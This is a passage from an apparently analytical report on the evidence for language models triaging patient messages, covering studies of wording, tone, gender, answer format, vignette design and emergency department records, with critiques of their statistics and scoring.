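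Typing errors also had fairly mild effects in Joshi's experiment, which covered other health tasks. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 conditions, even though some used text far messier than a normal message. Missing words understandably did the most harm, since a missing word may be the symptom.

Results were worse on the exam-style cases, which tested diagnosis. Changes as trivial as capital letters or extra spaces lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. *The Medium is the Message* reports an average fall of 7.5 points when the model read an ordinary case description and 7.6 when it read a conversation of several turns, which doesn't support its claim that conversation amplifies the problem.

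No clinician read the rewritten texts in this study. The typing errors and spaces almost certainly did not alter the illness described, but there is no way to tell whether the changes in tone, which had the largest effect, altered it.

### When the human readers changed their answers too

*MedPerturb* added human readers, whom it calls "clinicians". They were 36 American medical students, about a third of them in their first two years. Three students read each of the 800 versions, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

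The study's headline finding is that gender and style influence models more than people. The evidence is a measure called mutual information, which captures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the rewrite:

> mutual information = sum, over the four possible pairs of answers, of P(pair) × log[P(pair) ÷ (P(original answer) × P(rewrite answer))]

Here P is a share of cases. A high score is supposed to mean stable decisions, but the score also depends on how varied the answers are. Suppose a student orders tests for 50 of 100 cases and, after the rewrite, reverses five of those decisions and five of the others. The student scores 0.37 (with natural logarithms). A model that orders tests for all 100 cases both times scores zero, though none of its answers changed. The models in the study recommended tests for nearly everyone and self-management for almost no one, so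 they would have scored low even if the rewrites had had no effect. This measure therefore can't establish the study's main finding, though the finding may be true.

Other results in the study suggest that the students were quite sensitive to tone. The majority of students and the majority of models agreed about self-management on only 38% of the original cancer cases, but on 94% of the colourful versions. The models had almost never recommended self-management for these patients in the original versions, so agreement must have risen mainly because the students recommended it much less.

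They may have been right to. In one original message, a patient on chemotherapy feels lightheaded and almost passed out when she got up. In the colourful version, she also asks whether she should be heading to the emergency room. In the hedged version, she suggests low blood pressure as the cause and says that it could be nothing. The colourful rewrites lengthened the cancer cases from an average of 108 words to 159, and it's hard to add that much text without adding information.

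Format also affected the students. GPT-4 played both doctor and patient to turn each exam-style case into a conversation, then summarised the patient's replies. Working from these summaries, the students recommended self-management over 30% more often and tests or referrals about 20% less often, while the models' overall rates hardly changed. It is unclear whether the models' steadiness is a strength, because the summaries left out some facts. In the sample case of a man with a rash, the summary omits his age and sex. A clinician who reads only an AI-written summary may also decide differently from one who reads the original, which matters for any service that relies on clinicians to catch the software's errors.

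### Ten physicians and gentler rewrites

*Sense and Sensitivity* used practising physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. Its rewrites were also much lighter. GPT-4o wrote them and was told to add at most one or two intensifiers or hedges per sentence. In the worked example of colourful tone, a post about arms that hurt after sneezing gains only the word "really".

The 1,954 cases produced 6,232 scenarios (versions of a case). Three physicians read each of 2,454 scenarios, giving 7,356 annotations in total. The five models gave 226,191 responses, and the majority response across a model's three runs counted as its answer. The reference label for every scenario was the majority vote of the three physicians who had read the original case. Only the Reddit posts and cancer messages have scenarios with altered tone, because the other texts are not in a patient's words.

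On the original texts, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time, slightly ahead of the physicians at 90.5%. Rewording the texts in a colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. The accuracy of MedGemma-27B, a model built for medicine, never fell by more than 3.6 points, but its 74.2% on the original texts was the lowest of the five.

The physicians' accuracy also fell under colourful tone, by about five points, but part of that fall comes from the scoring. Each physician's own vote helped to set the label for the original text. Three different physicians read the rewrite, and they would sometimes have disagreed with the first three even if the text had been identical. The tone itself therefore probably affected the physicians less than the five-point fall suggests. The models had no such advantage on the original text, because they did not help to set the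 label.

### The check on cases where physicians did not change

A supplier could still object that the rewrites altered the cases. Someone who writes "really painful" may be in more pain, in which case a different answer would not be an error. To address this, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for the original and the rewrite. If a rewrite had added something that ought to change the decision, most physicians should have changed their answer, which would have excluded the case. This filter excluded between 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the rewrite and the question. The table gives the change in accuracy on the remaining cases, in percentage points, averaged over the four kinds of rewrite. The visit figure for DeepSeek-R1-32B comes from the study's detailed results, because the −12.5 in its summary table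 is inconsistent with both those results and the overall loss.

| | Overall | Visit | Test or referral | Self-management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −2.5 | −3.4 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −6.0 | −2.6 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −16.3 | −15.6 | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −22.5 | −19.5 | −0.7 |

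The physicians' +0.8 is not evidence that they are robust, because choosing cases where their majority answer stayed the same almost guarantees that their score will barely change. The models' losses are more informative, since nobody chose the cases based on the models' answers.

How much of the original effect remains depends on the model. With colourful tone alone, GPT-4o loses an average of 5.4 points across the three questions on these cases, about half the 10.1 it lost before, so the objection was partly right about GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-32B still loses 14.8 points, compared with 15.9 before.

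The check is limited, as the study acknowledges, because the same yes-or-no answer does not prove that two versions are clinically equivalent. The question about visits covers everything from a routine appointment to an emergency department, so these experiments measure whether a patient gets care and only indirectly how soon. A physician could read one version of the chest message as "today" and another as "some time this month", and answer yes to both. Likewise, if a model moved the chest message from urgent to routine, its answer would still be yes and the experiment would record no change.

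The largest loss in the table also looks odd. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored about 61% on the visit question after each of the four rewrites, whether GPT-4o had swapped "he" for "she" or added hedges. Such different edits would not normally reduce accuracy by such similar amounts. Perhaps the model is fragile to any change, or perhaps something about passing the text through GPT-4o caused the fall. The benchmark does not include a control version that GPT-4o copied out without changing gender or tone, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

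### Gender

Gender affected GPT-4o less than tone did. On the cases where physicians stayed consistent, swapping the patient's gender lowered the model's score by 1.4 points on average, compared with 5.4 points for hedging. The researchers had already removed cases where gender obviously matters, such as pregnancy and prostate cancer.

*The Medium is the Message* reported that models' advice about visits changed more often for female patients, and that extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for them than for men. Such a gap can arise because the patient is described as female, or because the women in the dataset have harder cases. Swapping the stated gender helps to tell these apart, since a gap caused by the wording should reverse. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, MedGemma-27B was 8.5 points less accurate on the visit question for cases that originally described women. It was still 5.5 points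 less accurate on those cases after they were changed to describe men, so most of the gap seems to come from the cases rather than the stated gender.

### Too much care or too little

For patient safety, whether a model errs toward too much or too little care matters more than how many errors it makes. Most models in *Sense and Sensitivity* recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. In one case, a patient had stomach pain after a somewhat spicy lunch. When GPT-4o added a few hedges to the text, all five models switched from recommending no tests to recommending tests, while the physicians saw no need for tests in either version.

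But the models were not reliably cautious. On the self-management question, Qwen2.5-32B escalated fewer cases unnecessarily than several other models, but under some rewrites it missed needed care substantially more often. DeepSeek-R1-32B often made both kinds of error on the other two questions. In another example, a cancer patient had pain and difficulty swallowing for a week. The hedged version added little more than "some" and "likely", yet four of the five models stopped recommending both a visit and tests, although the physicians wanted both each time.

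Smaller or untuned models can be worse. *HerHealthEval* (2026) tested a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, without further training, on messages about women's health. The model classified 71.8% of the 174 cases labelled "see a doctor" as routine. Its overall accuracy was 66.7%, barely above the 64.4% it would have scored by always choosing the most common label.

Ignoring tone would not be ideal for the chest message either, because the patient is playing the symptoms down, and a good triage nurse would notice and correct for that. *BayesBench* (2026) simulated patients who exaggerate or understate their symptoms, sending one message at a time. The models could tell which kind of patient was writing but did not reliably use this when they set the urgency. When the patients described their symptoms accurately, larger models tended to shift cases that needed observation towards "routine", while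 smaller ones shifted them towards "urgent". A supplier therefore can't assume that a more capable model will err on the side of caution.

### Newer evidence, and which facts reach the model

Developers have since replaced many of these models with more capable ones, so the exact losses may no longer apply. Later experiments give conflicting results on how much a patient's way of speaking still matters.

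The strongest evidence against an effect of wording is *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026), which rewrote 400 real cases in six registers (styles of speech) and two languages. Eight models ran three times on each version, 115,200 calls in all, and their diagnoses did not depend on the register. Each model received the full medical facts at once, with no follow-up questions, and the experiment measured diagnosis, not urgency.

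*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports the opposite, that clinical language models lose accuracy when patients tell the story themselves. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) also reports this. In its tests, models including GPT-4o question a simulated patient over several turns, and their diagnoses were markedly better when a patient with the same illness was more educated or more fluent. In one case, a patient with low health literacy talks about eating too much salt, and the model suggests a general stomach problem. The better-educated version first mentions rapid weight gain and swelling, which point to the heart.

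These results may be compatible. Style seems to matter little, at least for diagnosis, when the text includes all the relevant facts. But when patients must choose what to mention, style and content are hard to separate, and a less articulate patient supplies worse information. Online requests to a GP practice are closer to this second case, since patients often leave details out.

*Same Illness, Different Voice* also tries a remedy in which one call to the model extracts the clinical facts from the patient's account and a second call answers from those facts alone. This would remove "no rush" from the chest message. But the instructions also exclude delays caused by cost or distance, and any mention that a relative insisted the patient seek help. A three-week delay matters clinically whatever caused it, and relatives are sometimes the first to notice that someone is seriously ill.

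### Framing and language

Patients also phrase questions in ways that reflect their hopes and fears. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about treatments using paired questions such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?". The models received the same trial abstracts each time. Answers to the opposite framings agreed about the direction of the evidence 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question twice.

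Framing therefore raised the disagreement rate by about four percentage points, but nearly a quarter of the answers disagreed even when the question was repeated word for word. Without that repeated question, a reader would have attributed the full 28% disagreement rate to framing. The effect of framing grew when the simulated patient kept pressing the point over several turns. The questions were about treatments, so the size of the effect may differ for triage.

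The evidence on language is more limited. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, wrote 20 respiratory cases in standard English, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba-inflected English. In Pidgin, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 80% to 65%, and that of NatLAS, a model built for Nigerian languages, fell from 85% to 55%. Those falls amount to only three and six cases, so they justify a larger test but little more. *SIM-UT* (2026) found that a MedGemma chatbot for respiratory screening in India performed poorly when users mixed English and Hindi, which is common in informal WhatsApp messages there. A hospital whose patients write in several languages would need to test each language and the mixtures patients use.

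### From rewritten text to a working practice

Language models wrote the changes in tone in all three of the main studies, so "colourful" describes text that a model produced when asked to sound expressive. Frightened patients may write quite differently, for example by leaving things out or sending three short messages instead of one. The original texts did not come from a triage inbox either. People who post on Reddit have often decided that their problem can wait for a stranger's reply, and the cancer patients are invented.

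The physicians and the models also worked separately. In a real practice, a GP might overrule the model's label or rely on it without reading the message. GPT-4o's 3.6-point loss could barely affect patients if GPs usually overrule the label, but if they usually rely on it, they could also make mistakes they would not have made alone.

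## Vignette tests of triage and how the test itself changes the score

The rewording experiments mostly measured whether a model recommended care at all. Triage also requires deciding how soon the patient needs care, which researchers usually test with vignettes, short patient cases written for the test. Every vignette has a reference label, so a team can run a set on a new product within days of its release and count the errors. In February 2026, a vignette test in which a consumer chatbot missed half of the emergencies drew wide attention. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, then gave the same cases to six other models in four formats. The share of missed emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%, depending on the format.

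### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI released ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood results and pulse. They ran each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race (Black or white) and gender, whether the message included a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms, and whether it mentioned an obstacle to getting care.

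The prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter: A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) or D (go to the emergency department now). ChatGPT Health had to choose even if it would normally ask a question first, and to add a short explanation and a confidence score. Three physicians set the reference labels from published guidelines. Half of the vignettes had one correct letter, and the other half had two acceptable adjacent letters, such as C and D.

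On the vignettes with one correct triage letter, ChatGPT Health chose it in 318 of 480 responses (66.2%). It was most accurate in the middle of the scale and least accurate at the ends. It recommended a doctor's visit for 64.8% of the patients who could have stayed at home, and it rated 51.6% of the emergencies C. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that its confidence scores averaged 79.3% for right answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. With so small a difference, a safeguard that passed only low-confidence cases to a clinician would miss many of the errors.

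ChatGPT Health is also supposed to show a banner with the US suicide crisis line when a user may be at risk. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses to the version without measurements and in none of the 16 responses once the message included normal blood results. Across seven such scenarios, each in two versions, the banner appeared in only four of the 14 vignettes. Normal blood results do not make suicidal thoughts any less dangerous, so adding them should not have removed the banner.

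### Four vignettes behind the headline

The 51.6% comes from four vignettes. They describe two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when someone with diabetes lacks insulin), each with and without measurements. Each vignette received 16 responses, and 33 of the 64 responses rated the urgency too low. Of those 33, 28 were for asthma and five were for ketoacidosis with the blood results included. A press release from the hospital group Mount Sinai, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), reported that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care, but did not mention that there were only four such cases.

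One of the journal's reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues then added four textbook cases (stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. With these included, the miss rate falls from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Both figures depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is a rate for emergencies in general. The reviewer also noted that the 16 test conditions had barely changed the answers, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer separate tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed that the emergency sample was small but maintained that the failures were unambiguous and could cause harm.

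The asthma failures are more debatable. The patient is 36, has wheezed for 12 hours and has had only partial relief from using an inhaler four times. In one version, measurements show slightly low oxygen and slightly raised carbon dioxide, which Ramaswamy and colleagues read as a sign that the patient's breathing may soon fail. The other version keeps the label D but omits those measurements, which are the best evidence for an emergency. Of the 28 asthma failures, 13 were on the version with measurements, where the case for D is stronger. A physician who checked cases for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed with the D label for the asthma pair. The original three physicians had agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but all three had co-written the study and worked from the same guidelines, so outside clinicians might well agree less.

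### When relatives play the symptoms down

In the chest message, a remark of the kind the study tested might be "my wife thinks it's just the digging". On the vignettes with two acceptable letters, such remarks raised the share of changed recommendations from 8 of 240 (3.3%) to 32 of 240 (13.3%). Ramaswamy and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it doesn't, so the raw counts give

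> (32 ÷ 208) ÷ (8 ÷ 232) = 4.5

The published figure is larger because it estimates the effect within a single scenario, and some scenarios shifted much more readily than others. Whichever figure is used, the remark made a change about four times as likely, not twelve times.

The changes were also less alarming than the odds ratio suggests, because the remark made ChatGPT Health's borderline answers less stable but seldom unsafe. Of the 40 changes, 21 lowered the urgency and 19 raised it, and only 3 of the 480 responses to these borderline vignettes fell below the lower acceptable letter. On the vignettes with one right letter, the remark had no detectable effect on under-triage.

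That may not hold for other models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the original prompts for ketoacidosis without measurements on two other models. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in 8 of 8 variants without the remark and in 1 of 8 with it, while GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16. These are single runs of one case, but they are reason enough for a supplier to test the model it sells.

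### The same cases in four formats

For their main experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the 60 vignettes without the remark or the obstacle to care. They gave each vignette to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, twice in most formats. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in Australia, where they work.

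The first format was the original prompt, word for word. In the second, a language model rewrote each case as a patient's message, and the six models replied in their own words. The third kept the original wording but removed the instructions about letters, confidence and questions. The fourth used the patient's message but required a single-letter answer. The researchers had instructed the rewriting model to keep every fact, but a physician who compared the texts found that 8 of the 60 rewrites had changed the urgency or the content. The researchers replaced those eight before the test.

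| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Forced letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's message | Forced letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six points, while the rate of missed emergencies tripled. Accuracy dropped only when the models both read a message in a patient's wording and answered in free text instead of choosing a letter.

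The way free text was converted to a letter largely explains this. Two language models acted as judges and scored the main recommendation, ignoring advice about what to do if something changed. In the format with the 50% rate, every missed emergency was scored C. For ketoacidosis without blood results, the typical answer told the patient that this looked like ketoacidosis and advised them to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. The scale has nothing between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the judges had to choose one of these for "today", and they did not always choose the same one. Of six answers to this case in its original wording, one judge counted one as emergency care and the other counted five. The chest message would have the same problem, because its patient needs a clinician the same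 day and no letter means that.

However, ChatGPT Health did worse than the six models on the asthma patient whose case included measurements, even with the same format. With the original prompt, the six models sent this patient to the emergency department in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16. ChatGPT Health appears from the study log to have been running on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, which might explain the gap.

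The models gave new answers in each of the four formats, so requiring a single letter may have changed the advice itself as well as its scoring. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. An earlier version of their title blamed format and "not model capability", but they later softened it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to the replication, but they had answered similar objections during peer review. They said that requiring the model to answer with a letter makes results reproducible, and that they had not tried other prompts. They also argued that models do best on tidy, complete vignettes, so the error rate with real patients would probably be higher. The replication gives that argument little support, because patient-style wording with a forced letter scored slightly better than the original prompt. But the patient-style versions kept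 every fact, and real patients leave facts out, so it is still unclear whether models make more errors with real patients.

### Why free text does not rescue the models

Fraile Navarro and colleagues had first run a smaller experiment on 17 cases of their own. One was a different asthma attack, which they gave to each of five models 25 times requiring a letter as the answer and 25 times allowing free text. When they had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it every time. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

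Across all 17 cases, patient-style messages with free-text answers scored 70.1%, against 63.6% for the exam format. The early version of the paper concluded that natural interaction "rescues" triage. Fraile Navarro and colleagues no longer make that claim in general, because the difference reversed on the original study's cases. The smaller experiment had changed the background instructions, the message and the answer format at once, and one set of its patient-style messages left out measurements. Requiring the models to answer with a letter made three of them fail the first asthma case, but it removed all the misses on the ketoacidosis case when the patient's message left out blood results.

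None of the formats was a real conversation either. In free text, 60% of the answers depended on something the patient would have to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question, but nobody replied. The judges scored the first response as if it were the final advice.

Changing the instructions can affect the score as much as changing the form of the answer. When the researchers added a long prompt before the patient-style messages, telling the model to reason like a frontline clinician, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0%, up from 74.2% in plain free text, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.8% to 66.7%. These are single runs, but a supplier that reports only its best prompt could be hiding differences this large.

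The intended reader can also change the score. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* (Gökmen, Maden and Zengin, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 Instant on 24 cases with red flags, which are signs that call for urgent assessment. The model under-triaged 10 cases when the prompt told it to answer a patient, 6 when told to advise a general physician and 3 when told to advise a specialist. Each combination ran only once, so some of the difference may be chance. The scoring may also have contributed, because a response with reassurance likely to delay care counted as under-triage even if it also included urgent wording, and a model asked to use patient-friendly language may well reassure more.

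Models show a related weakness on exam questions. Bedi and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical questions with "none of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. The models' accuracy fell. A model that had worked out the diagnosis should have noticed that it was no longer on the list, so some of the original score probably came from recognising a familiar answer among the options. The altered questions are also harder for people, who have to rule out every other option, so the fall overstates how much the models relied on recognition. A high score on exam questions is therefore poor evidence of how well a model will triage an inbox, where messages arrive without a list of options.

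### Overall accuracy and missed emergencies

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, ran the same 960 prompts on OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up medical literature before it answers. Two of the researchers had also worked on the ChatGPT Health study. OpenEvidence under-triaged in 12.5% of its responses to emergencies, all of them in versions without measurements. Remarks from relatives had no detectable effect. It over-triaged 68.0% of the patients who could have stayed at home, slightly more than ChatGPT Health did.

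Its published accuracy of 71.3% excludes 31 responses in which it declined to choose a level. Counting those as wrong lowers its accuracy to about 66.7%, almost the same as ChatGPT Health's 66.2%. Two products can have nearly the same overall score while one misses four times as many emergencies, although this comparison depends on the same four vignettes as before.

Two tests from autumn 2026 cover more emergencies and newer models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, 50 of which called for emergency care. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 50 cases in Chinese, 25 of them emergencies. The cases included reassuring wording and patients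 who played down their symptoms. In the table, accuracy for the respiratory test includes answers within an acceptable range. The last column gives the share of respiratory questions with clinically consistent answers in both runs. For the urology test, it gives the share of cases with the same triage level in all three runs.

| Test and model | Accuracy | Under-triage, all cases | Under-triage, emergencies | Consistent across runs |
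|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory: ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 4.7% | 8.0% | 94.0% |
| Respiratory: Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0% | 9.3% | 16.0% | 89.3% |
| Respiratory: Grok 4.1 | 75.3% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 84.7% |
| Urology: Qwen 3.8-MAX | 94.0% | 3.3% | 0% | 92% |
| Urology: GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.3% | 4.0% | 0% | 94% |
| Urology: DeepSeek V4 | 91.3% | 4.7% | 0% | 90% |
| Urology: Ant Afu | 88.7% | 2.7% | 0% | 96% |
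| Urology: Kimi 3.0 | 88.7% | 6.0% | 1.3% | 84% |
| Urology: Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 8.7% | 6.7% | 78% |

In the respiratory test, under-triage was more common among emergencies than overall. In urology it was less common among emergencies, because most errors there were mix-ups between a routine appointment and staying at home. ChatGPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 both had an overall under-triage rate of about 4.7%, but ChatGPT-5.5 missed four of 50 emergencies and DeepSeek V4 missed none. The two tests can't be used to rank the models, because their cases, languages and scales differ and because in urology no difference in accuracy between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

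The respiratory figures for emergencies also do not add up. ChatGPT-5.5 gave 42 acceptable answers and under-triaged 4, which leaves 4 of the 50 emergencies unaccounted for. Those 4 can't be over-triage, because the reference label was already the highest level, and at most 2 can be missing recommendations, because only 2 of the model's 150 answers lacked one. The other two models have similar gaps. A safer measure is the share of emergencies without an acceptable answer, which was 16% for ChatGPT-5.5, 28% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 38% for Grok 4.1.

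One urology case shows why same-day advice can't always be counted as safe. A 58-year-old with diabetes had a low fever and numbness and swelling between the genitals and anus, which may be early Fournier gangrene, an infection that destroys tissue quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 attributed the numbness partly to diabetes and suggested a routine clinic visit "today or tomorrow". Both urologists who rated the answers judged this unsafe, although the physician in the replication had accepted similar timing for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. An assessor therefore needs a clinician to judge what timing is safe for each condition.

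A response can give the correct triage letter and still include dangerous advice. For a patient with a trapped, swollen foreskin, Kimi and DeepSeek correctly recommended emergency care but also explained in detail how to push it back without help, which could delay treatment.

### Running the same case again

Because a patient gets only one answer, Cai and colleagues also counted the emergencies that a model missed in at least one of three runs. Claude Opus 4.8 missed 3 of 25 (12%) by this measure, nearly twice its miss rate per response. A test that ran each case once could have found anywhere from none to all three of these missed emergencies.

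Consistent answers can still be unsafe. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, tested gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, on Japanese vignettes with ten possible actions, from resting to calling an ambulance. Reducing sampling randomness to zero raised agreement between runs on the urgent cases from about 0.45 to above 0.9. Under-triage stayed between 99.7% and 100% in every setting, which Harada describes as "more stably wrong". For a sudden severe headache that worsened with movement, the usual answer was self-care.

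The near-total failure may not show that the model is bad at triage. The prompt told it to behave like a layperson and avoid medical advice, and the permitted actions included asking relatives and searching online, so the model may have been predicting what an ordinary person would do. The 1,422 urgent responses also came from only six scenarios, and no clinicians set the reference labels. Still, the audit found that many answers gave the timing as immediate but the action as self-care, a problem that a scorer looking only for urgent language would have missed.

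### What an assessor should require

A supplier's vignette test should include enough urgent cases, spread over many conditions, to give a usable estimate, and the supplier should set the pass mark before the test. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* is a good model. It used 406 urgent cases, each rated by at least three physicians. The product would pass only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate was below 5%. It missed 28 cases (6.9%, interval 4.6% to 9.8%) and so failed, although it easily passed on over-triage. Without a pass mark, the supplier could have advertised that its product caught 93% of urgent cases.

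The test's answer format should match the product. If the software labels each message in a practice's queue, a forced choice is realistic, but the scale should include a same-day level. For a chatbot, the test should use free-text answers, plus a second format to show how much the score depends on the form of the answer. Both tests should run each case several times and report the worst run as well as the average.

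Scoring free-text answers also requires a written rule for conditional advice. Xiao and colleagues scored the recommendation that applied to the symptoms in the message and ignored advice about findings the patient had not reported. Under that rule, "be seen today, and go to hospital if your ketones are high" counts as same-day care. Their scale had a separate level for same-day care, so readers could see that this answer was one level too low for ketoacidosis.

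Results should also report disagreement among clinicians. The physician in the replication reviewed 15 contested answers, and the physician's own judgement of the right urgency fell within the reference range for only 6. Xiao and colleagues dropped ten questions because they could not establish a stable reference answer. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also removes some of the cases that a triage nurse would find hardest. A supplier that does this should say how many cases it removed and test them separately with a range of acceptable answers.

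Finally, a test should answer the questions a chatbot asks. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model that asks about ketones gets the same reading before anyone scores its advice. They consider this the most important experiment the field has yet to run.

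## Evidence from patient records, people using the tools, and reported incidents

The vignette tests used written cases, and nobody acted on the answers. Hospital records come closer to practice because the patients were real and a clinician had to decide how urgent each one was. Experiments with clinicians and the public show what people do when the software gives them a wrong answer, which records cannot.

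### Models tested on past emergency visits

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general language models on 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki. Each model assigned a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 on the Emergency Severity Index, based on the patient's age, symptoms and, where recorded, vital signs and level of consciousness. The reference label was the level that one of 25 emergency physicians had chosen when the patient arrived.

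The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two labels. An error of one level gets a penalty of 1, and an error of three levels gets a penalty of 9.

> weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty expected by chance is the average penalty after randomly shuffling the model's labels among the patients. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the model did no better than the shuffled labels. Kappa penalizes under-triage and over-triage equally, so, like accuracy, it does not distinguish between them.

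| Model | Weighted kappa | Same level as the physician | Average lean towards higher urgency, in levels | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | 0.22 | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | 0.46 | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | 0.67 | 7.6% |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | 0.74 | 7.1% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | 0.26 | 2.1% |
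| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | 0.15 | 3.8% |

The study's abstract reports a best accuracy of 61.7% and gives Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek the same score, 0.467. The table instead uses the detailed results, which put Claude well behind DeepSeek. These are more believable because a separate comparison on identical patients also found Claude well behind.

Both accuracy figures leave out the 3,794 patients for whom DeepSeek gave no usable answer, for example because it named a clinic that does not exist. A hospital using the model would still have to handle those patients, and counting them as failures lowers DeepSeek's accuracy from 59.4% to 53.7%.

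GPT-5 Instant had the worst kappa, but its average bias was the smallest because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The models also had to predict which patients the physicians would admit, and GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of them.

These results provide little evidence about the models' sensitivity to wording, because the researchers tested them on standardised English vignettes converted from the records rather than on the original notes.

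Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, kept more of the original language by transcribing triage conversations at a hospital in Lille and training three systems on them. A panel of three senior emergency physicians set the reference labels. The best-performing system, URGENTIAPARSE, combines a French model related to BERT with a set of decision trees. It reportedly matched the panel for 90.0% of patients.

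During training, however, its accuracy reached 100% on the 526 patients it was learning from and stayed at about 50% on the 131 held back for validation. This is severe overfitting, meaning that the system had memorised its training cases and learned little that carried over to new ones. The 90% appears to come from pooling the two groups:

> (526 × 1.0 + 131 × 0.5) ÷ 657 = 0.90

The reported sensitivity for urgent patients supports the same conclusion. It was calculated from all 90 urgent patients in the dataset, but the validation group had only about 19. The best estimate of sensitivity for new patients is therefore about 50%. Lansiaux and colleagues warn of severe overfitting but still rank this system first.

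The study's comparison with nurses is no more reliable. The results table implies that about 330 of the nurses' labels were more than one level away from the panel's, but elsewhere the study reports 47. The claim that the system outperformed nurses depends on which figure is right.

The 657 patients were also fewer than 1% of the hospital's 73,236 visits in those months. Volunteer nurses made the recordings, probably at calmer moments, and only four patients were in the most urgent class. Lee and colleagues' Korean conversations included no patients from the two most urgent levels, because asking for consent could have delayed treatment. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) also excluded anyone who needed immediate resuscitation. These exclusions are reasonable, but they leave the tools largely untested on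 the sickest patients.

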